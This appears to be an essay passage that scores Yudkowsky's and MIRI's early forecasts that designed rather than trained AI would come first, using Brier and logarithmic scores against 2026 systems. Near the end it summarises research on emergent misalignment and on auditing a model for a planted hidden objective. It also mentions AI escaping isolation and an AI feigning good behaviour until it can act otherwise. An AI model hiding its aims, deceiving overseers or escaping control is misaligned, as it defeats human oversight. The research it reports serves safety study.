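Sabien also argued that people mistake MIRI's illustrations for forecasts. When others insisted that any competent company would keep a powerful AI cut off from the internet, MIRI argued that the AI could escape even then. Companies now routinely connect their systems to the internet, and some people conclude that MIRI predicted wrongly. In the same way, Sabien wrote, Yudkowsky had been saying that alignment would be hard even if you built the AI out of parts you thoroughly understood.

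In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky tells designers to prepare for difficult cases whether or not they are likely, which gives the comparison some support. But MIRI discussed the isolated AI because other people kept proposing it, whereas designed AI was Yudkowsky's own proposal. He founded an institute to build one and expected to succeed, so designed AI can't have been only a generous assumption he granted to his opponents.

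### Yudkowsky's own later accounts

Yudkowsky has commented several times on how his old views turned out, including after DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The program learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. According to the quotations in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his side of the debate than Hanson's, because the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without such knowledge.

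AlphaGo Zero was a trained neural network, yet Yudkowsky counted it as a success for "architecture" in 2017. He evidently didn't think his side of the debate had depended on people writing the program's skills by hand. That is compatible with what he wrote in 2008, when he expected an AI to learn most of what it knew. But 1a3orn notes that the most general systems, such as GPT-4, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's position better.

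In a written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky recalled arguing against Hanson that one architecture could handle many subjects, since people design cars without having a special part of the brain for it. He said events had since gone even further in that direction than he had, because GPT-3 had "less architectural complexity" and generalised more than he had argued it would. 1a3orn searched the book of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, but his later account is poor evidence of what he said in 2008.

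Yudkowsky presents this as a victory over Hanson, but he also admits that he had expected an AI with general abilities to need a more complicated architecture than GPT-3 has. A simpler architecture leaves less for people to design.

He also told Ngo that recent progress had used huge amounts of computing because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of a basic fact about computer science. So he still believed that better designers could have managed with much less. This restatement of his claim about method is hard to test, since a failure to find the efficient design can always be blamed on the designers.

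In a discussion with Christiano the same year, he said that he had come off better than Hanson. He also described bold predictions that he had seen come true, but credited them to other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had predicted that deep learning (training networks with many layers) would work at all, and Dario Amodei had predicted that stacking more layers would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of petering out.

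Eliezer Yudkowsky made his plainest concession in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he used to tell people that stacking more layers of transformers wouldn't lead all the way to general AI, but that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected from this approach. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He was admitting that he had underestimated one kind of trained AI. He could have doubted transformers and still expected some other kind of trained AI to arrive before a designed one.

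Yudkowsky has also conceded that his early dates were wrong. In a 2021 essay written as a dialogue, he quotes his teenage self, who wrote in 1999 that "the most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020", and says he was "plainly and simply wrong". This is one of the few forecasts to give both a date and a kind of AI, since a seed AI is designed by definition. But the sentence continues "nanowar, before 2015", so he expected a catastrophe before the seed AI. In the essay he discusses the mistaken dates but doesn't mention the kind of AI.

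Yudkowsky has conceded that trained networks went further than he expected, and has restated his belief in the power of good design. He does not say in these remarks whether he once expected a designed AI to come first.

| Reader | Claim about Yudkowsky | Text relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | He thought of coding, not training, as the way to improve AI | Debate, page 436 |
| 1a3orn | He expected hand-coded AI before copied brains | Debate, page 26 |
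| Collier | He assumed that AIs would be crafted | Writings of 2006 and 2008, no passage quoted |
| Harms | His argument doesn't depend on architecture | The book of 2025 |
| Gwern | He never denied that neural networks can work | *Logical or Connectionist AI?* |
| Bouchard | He favoured symbolic AI until about 2016 (since marked as unreliable) | Memory of a Facebook discussion |
| Sabien | He was fairly agnostic about method | Personal acquaintance |
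| Yudkowsky, in 2021 | He had argued that one architecture could handle many subjects | Memory of the debate |

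## Scoring each claim against the AI systems that were built

Trained AI is far ahead of designed AI in 2026, so anyone who forecast that designed AI would come first should lose points, and confident forecasters should lose more. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for designed AI coming first, so the probabilities below illustrate how he would score under different readings of his words.

### What people had built by the end of 2026

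According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, all the most advanced models are Transformer neural networks. Ordinary software runs the network and connects it to tools such as a web browser, but the network's abilities come from training, so these systems are trained AIs. People are also writing less and less of the surrounding software. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

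Whether any of them is the first *general* AI depends on the definition. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) gave one from the period in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book in which *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* appeared. They used the term for systems that can solve many kinds of complex problems, can learn to solve new ones that they didn't know about when they were created, and have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. The leading systems of 2026 meet the first condition easily and the second fairly well, but whether they meet the third is debatable. On a loose definition like this one, the first general AI has arrived, and it is a trained AI.

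A strict definition of general AI requires a machine that can do all the intellectual work people do, including deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lagged far behind them in choosing goals. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, similarly reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By the strict definition, nobody has built a general AI yet, and the forecast is still open.

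Under the strict definition, a designed AI could still come first, but that looks unlikely. If a trained AI wrote a successor line by line, the successor wouldn't count as designed here, even if it were perfectly transparent, because people wouldn't have written it. The scores below use the loose definition unless marked as strict.

### Whether today's systems are seed AIs

A seed AI would be designed to understand and rewrite its own code. Nobody designed today's systems that way, but they do some of the self-improvement a seed AI was meant to do.

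That part has grown, according to Anthropic's figures. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result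 didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

The four stages Yudkowsky described in 2002 fit this situation surprisingly well. In the third stage, the AI does a significant part of the work while human creativity drives overall progress. One Anthropic employee gave almost the same description, saying that people have the ideas and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

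This differs from what he had in mind in two important ways. A seed AI would modify its own mind directly, whereas Claude mostly works on the programs and experiments that people use to produce the next model. And a whole company improves, made up of researchers, many copies of a model and many computers. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* similarly argues that the older vision captured something essential but misunderstood the mechanism, because progress doesn't come from a single intelligence improving itself.

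The AI Security Institute uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, with no human intervention, and no company has announced that. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that humans were still involved. According to the headline of ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the leading laboratories think the scenario is near. In October, Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) described companies that were warning about self-improving AI while working to build it.

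Yudkowsky deserves credit for expecting AI to take over much of the work of improving AI, at a time when few people discussed the idea. But that expectation is separate from a forecast about how people would make the first AI, and it doesn't make that forecast any more accurate.

### Two ways to score a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The best-known one comes from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who wanted a way to mark weather forecasts that forecasters couldn't exploit. For a yes-or-no event, the usual modern form of the Brier score is

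(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The version that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2. In his example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who had simply said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

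The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster really believes that the probability is q but announces p. The penalty she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when p = q, so she does best to say what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property "strictly proper".

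The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones score further below 0. Gneiting and Raftery trace it at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, the statistician who later introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion.

If designed AI did not come first, the outcome is 0. The Brier score is then p² and the logarithmic score is ln(1 − p):

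| Illustrative probability that designed AI comes first | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.22 |

The two rules differ most when someone is almost certain and wrong. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic penalty to −4.61. At p = 1 the Brier score is 1, while the logarithmic score is minus infinity. Yudkowsky remarked in 1998 that thought "has to be programmed BY HAND". If he had meant this literally, with no room for doubt, his logarithmic score would stay at minus infinity however many of his later predictions came true.

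A forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.8 should expect to be wrong one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence about their skill. This miss was three times as likely if the right probability was 0.4 as if it was 0.8 (0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3), which is real but modest evidence against the more confident forecaster.

### Scoring the forecast when its meaning is unclear

In September 1998 Yudkowsky compared design separately with evolution, brain-copying and neural networks, and ranked design ahead each time. Together those remarks imply a high probability that the first general AI, if anyone built one, would be designed. If we take that probability as 0.9 and count the prediction as false, his Brier score is 0.81, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

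*Creating Friendly AI*, from 2001, is harder to score because Yudkowsky predicted that designers would succeed if their rivals had no more computing power and all else was equal. A reader might put his probability at 0.8 if they ignore that condition, or at 0.4 if they take it seriously and remember that he thought all else was rarely equal.

Suppose the scorer is 60% sure that the text meant 0.8 and 40% sure that it meant 0.4. The expected Brier score is

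0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.448

It's tempting to average the probabilities first. That gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and a forecast of 0.64 scores 0.64² = 0.410, which is lower. (The 0.64 here is a probability. By coincidence, it is also the Brier score for a forecast of 0.8.)

The second calculation is wrong because it scores a forecast that Yudkowsky didn't make on either reading. He meant either 0.8 or 0.4, and the scorer doesn't know which. Because squaring makes the penalty grow faster than the probability, the chance that he was very confident raises the expected penalty more than the chance that he was doubtful lowers it. The gap between the two results, 0.038, is the variance of the scorer's guesses about p, so it disappears only when the scorer is sure which probability he meant. The logarithmic score shows the same effect, with an expected score of −1.17 compared with −1.02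 for the averaged forecast.

There is also a case for giving the 2001 forecast no score, because it was conditional and its condition wasn't met. The companies that trained the leading systems had far more computing power than any group trying to design a mind by hand, so the race that Yudkowsky described never took place. Scoring the forecast anyway requires guessing an overall probability that he didn't state. Such a guess seems reasonable, since his "default" scenario in the same book was a designed seed AI, but the resulting score deserves less weight than the one for 1998.

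By December 2008, his default was an AI whose makers had only shallow insight. His probability for a designed AI might have been about 0.2, which scores 0.04, or 0.5, which scores 0.25, depending on what he meant by "default".

Muehlhauser's 2013 remark about a "kluge of machine learning" also suggests a probability of 0.2 or less for designed AI, so he scores 0.04 or better. This is to the institute's credit, but he made the remark fifteen years after the 1998 messages, by which time there was much more evidence about which methods were working.

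Using the strict definition would change these scores very little. If there is still a 5% chance that a designed AI will be the first to meet that definition, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.61, compared with 0.64 on the loose definition. Uncertainty about what Yudkowsky meant affects the scores much more than uncertainty about what counts as general AI.

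### The method claim and the plan

The 1998 method claim was that only design would work, which was wrong on the loose definition. At a probability of 0.9, it scores 0.81, the same as the 1998 forecast. A fair scorer would count the two as one mistake, because the forecast follows from the claim.

The claim that design is *more efficient* than training can't be scored yet, because nobody has built a designed general AI whose cost could be compared with that of the trained ones. The success of training is still evidence against the claim, since companies with a lot of money at stake had strong reason to look for a cheaper method.

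Anthropic's account of its own work also counts against Yudkowsky's 1998 belief that AI advances through rare breakthroughs. Anthropic agrees that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, but says most progress happens between them, when researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Yudkowsky gave this kind of work too little credit. In his defense, researchers would have had nothing worth enlarging without the breakthroughs. But the Transformer is an insight into how to make a network learn, and it doesn't explain how the trained network thinks.

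Whether design is *workable* is still an open question. The claim had no deadline, so it can't fail on a particular date. Nobody has succeeded in the 28 years since *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but few people have made a serious attempt with substantial resources. For example, Goertzel and Pennachin had a complete design for a general AI called Novamente, but had written about a quarter of it when they described it in their book. The lack of success is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than it would be if large companies had spent billions of dollars trying.

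The plan failed, since the institute didn't build a seed AI, but as a sincere statement of intention it gets no score.

A scorer could use the probability Yudkowsky gave his own project of producing the first general AI. A probability of 0.3 gives a Brier score of 0.09, and 0.02 gives 0.0004. Lower scores are better, but anyone can get one as low as the second by expecting to fail. Yudkowsky's hopes were much higher in 2001, but his estimated date for success depended on funding that never came, so that forecast cannot be scored either.

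### What other people expected around 2002

A bad score could mean that Yudkowsky had poor judgment, or that the question was hard and nearly everyone got it wrong. The obvious comparison is with the small group of people who were then trying to build general AI.

The closest comparison is the entrepreneur Peter Voss, whose *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) argued for engineering a general AI instead of evolving one. He thought evolution was "extremely inefficient" and its solutions "generally opaque". He used the term "seed AI" for a system that starts with a few carefully chosen abilities and eventually understands its own design well enough to improve it. Like Yudkowsky, he rejected typing knowledge into a database. He wanted the system's abilities to be "learned, not coded", and planned to store them in a network that would reorganise itself as it learned.

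Voss therefore favored neural networks, but he didn't expect the kind that succeeded. He complained that researchers were overwhelmingly focused on backpropagation, which the leading systems still rely on. He thought it unsuitable for a mind that has to learn continuously from experience, and wanted more work on other methods. He also believed existing hardware was good enough for practical general AI, and his prototype ran on a single ordinary PC, but he expected to need very substantial resources to reach the human level.

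The other contributors to Goertzel and Pennachin's volume had a wide range of ideas:

| Contributor | Proposed route to general AI |
|---|---|
| Pei Wang | A new kind of logic for reasoning with too little knowledge and time |
| Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin | A single design that combines logic, evolution, neural networks and other methods |
| Hugo de Garis | Evolve many small neural circuits and assemble them into a mind |
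| Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Łukasz Kaiser | Search through possible programs, with a mathematical theory as a guide |
| Vladimir Red'ko | Evolve populations of simple agents |
| Keith Hoyes | Build a mind around the ability to simulate three-dimensional scenes |

None of these is a proposal to train one very large network on a large share of everything people have written. According to the editors, most of the ambitious attempts at general AI up to then had been symbolic, and fewer had been based on neural networks. So Yudkowsky's failure to foresee such a network was ordinary. Several contributors, including Voss, also proposed designed AIs with parts that learn.

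These people weren't typical of AI researchers, most of whom weren't trying to build general AI and had no reason to predict how it would arrive. Voss joked that 80% of people in the field didn't believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest didn't believe machines could reach the human level soon, 80% of those left worked on narrow projects, and 80% of the remainder had a poor conceptual framework. That leaves one person in 625. The few who remained usually had their own designs to promote, so it isn't surprising that design was popular among them.

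Even people who gave up on building AI by hand didn't necessarily expect today's systems. In 2014 Muehlhauser interviewed the Icelandic researcher Kristinn Thórisson for MIRI's *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*. Thórisson had spent nearly two decades joining hand-built parts into large systems, but by then he called all methods of that kind "grossly insufficient" for general AI. He wanted to start with a small seed that would grow by reprogramming itself. Muehlhauser asked about researchers who preferred to keep extending the most useful existing techniques, such as deep learning, and see where they led. AI companies later did something close to this. Thórisson answered that working upwards without a guiding theory was essentially a blind search, which he considered one of the least promising ways to do science.

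But not everyone made this mistake. On the Extropians list in 2000, Eugene Leitl said that a superintelligence wouldn't come from explicit programming, and Matt Gingell proposed connecting a powerful learning system to raw pixels. Goertzel and Pennachin got the general direction no better than Yudkowsky did, but they showed a caution that his 1998 messages lack. They gave their own approach "an excellent chance" of success, then warned that researchers' intuitions about their own projects were "highly chancy" and that totally unrelated methods might win.

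Forecasters use a skill score to compare someone with a reference. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery give, it is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that does as well as the reference and negative for one that does worse. With Brier scores and a perfect score of zero, it comes to

1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score)

If Yudkowsky's probability was 0.8, his skill relative to someone who had no idea and said 0.5 is 1 − 0.64/0.25 = −1.56, which is terrible. If his peers would typically have said 0.7, their score is 0.49 and his skill relative to them is 1 − 0.64/0.49 = −0.31. In that case, he shared most of his apparent error with his peers. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by misreporting his beliefs. That is less of a worry with someone who didn't know he would be scored.

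### Why the requirement has no score

The success of trained AI is not evidence for or against the claim that only a designed AI can be Friendly. Evidence bears on a claim only if its likelihood depends on whether the claim is true. Companies trained neural networks because the method worked and made money, and they would have done so whether or not the result could be made Friendly.

To refute the requirement, someone would have to train an AI that became far more capable than people, rewrote itself many times and still treated people well when nobody could make it do so. The weaker version, that people can't *know* an AI is Friendly unless they designed it, would fail if people learned to read a trained network's goals well enough to predict correctly what it would do in situations unlike any they had tested, including after it had changed itself. No single observation could prove either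 version, because a better training method might always be possible. But if many capable people tried for decades and failed, the requirement would look much more plausible.

Research on today's models is relevant to these tests but falls far short of them. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour in ways its makers didn't intend, but a small change to the data can prevent this.

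Two other projects looked inside models. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to it, failed. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the steps by which a version of Claude produced its answers. They found that it picked out possible rhymes before writing a line of verse, but reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

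People who believe the requirement can point to the first finding and to the three-quarters of prompts that the researchers couldn't explain, while doubters can point to the successful audit and to how much more researchers can see now than in 2013. None of this settles the matter, because all these models are less capable than the AI the requirement is about. An AI that still needs people's approval may behave well for that reason alone, as in Yudkowsky's example of the machine that pleases people until it can manufacture smiles. Bad behaviour is also inconclusive, since later training may remove the fault that caused it. In the audit, the researchers had also planted the aim themselves and told the teams to look for one, whereas a superintelligence might hide its aims from people who didn't know whether there was anything to find.

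Such findings should change anyone's confidence in the requirement only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. If you start out undecided, and think misbehaviour like GPT-4o's was 90% likely if the requirement is true and 80% likely if it is false, your confidence in the requirement should rise from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

The table gives Brier scores on the loose definition of general AI.

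| Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Illustrative Brier score | Confidence in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast implied in 1998: designed AI will come first | Wrong | 0.81 at p = 0.9 | Medium, because it combines several remarks |
| Forecast in *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | Wrong if unconditional; no result if conditional | 0.448 with the 60/40 readings | Low, because of the condition |
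| Expectation in December 2008 | Designed AI did not come first | 0.04 at p = 0.2; 0.25 at p = 0.5 | Low, because "default" is ambiguous |
| Muehlhauser's expectation in 2013 | Roughly right | 0.04 at p = 0.2 | Fairly high |
| Method claim of 1998: only design can work | Wrong | 0.81 at p = 0.9 (the same error as the 1998 forecast) | High for that message, lower as a lasting view |
| Method claim: design is more efficient | No designed AI to compare; some evidence against | None | High |
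| Method claim: design is workable | No success so far; still open | None | High |
| Plan: the institute will build a seed AI | Not achieved | None as an intention; 0.09 if he gave it a 0.3 chance | High |
| Requirement: only designed AI can be Friendly | Not tested | None | High from 2006; medium for 2001, when he allowed exceptions |
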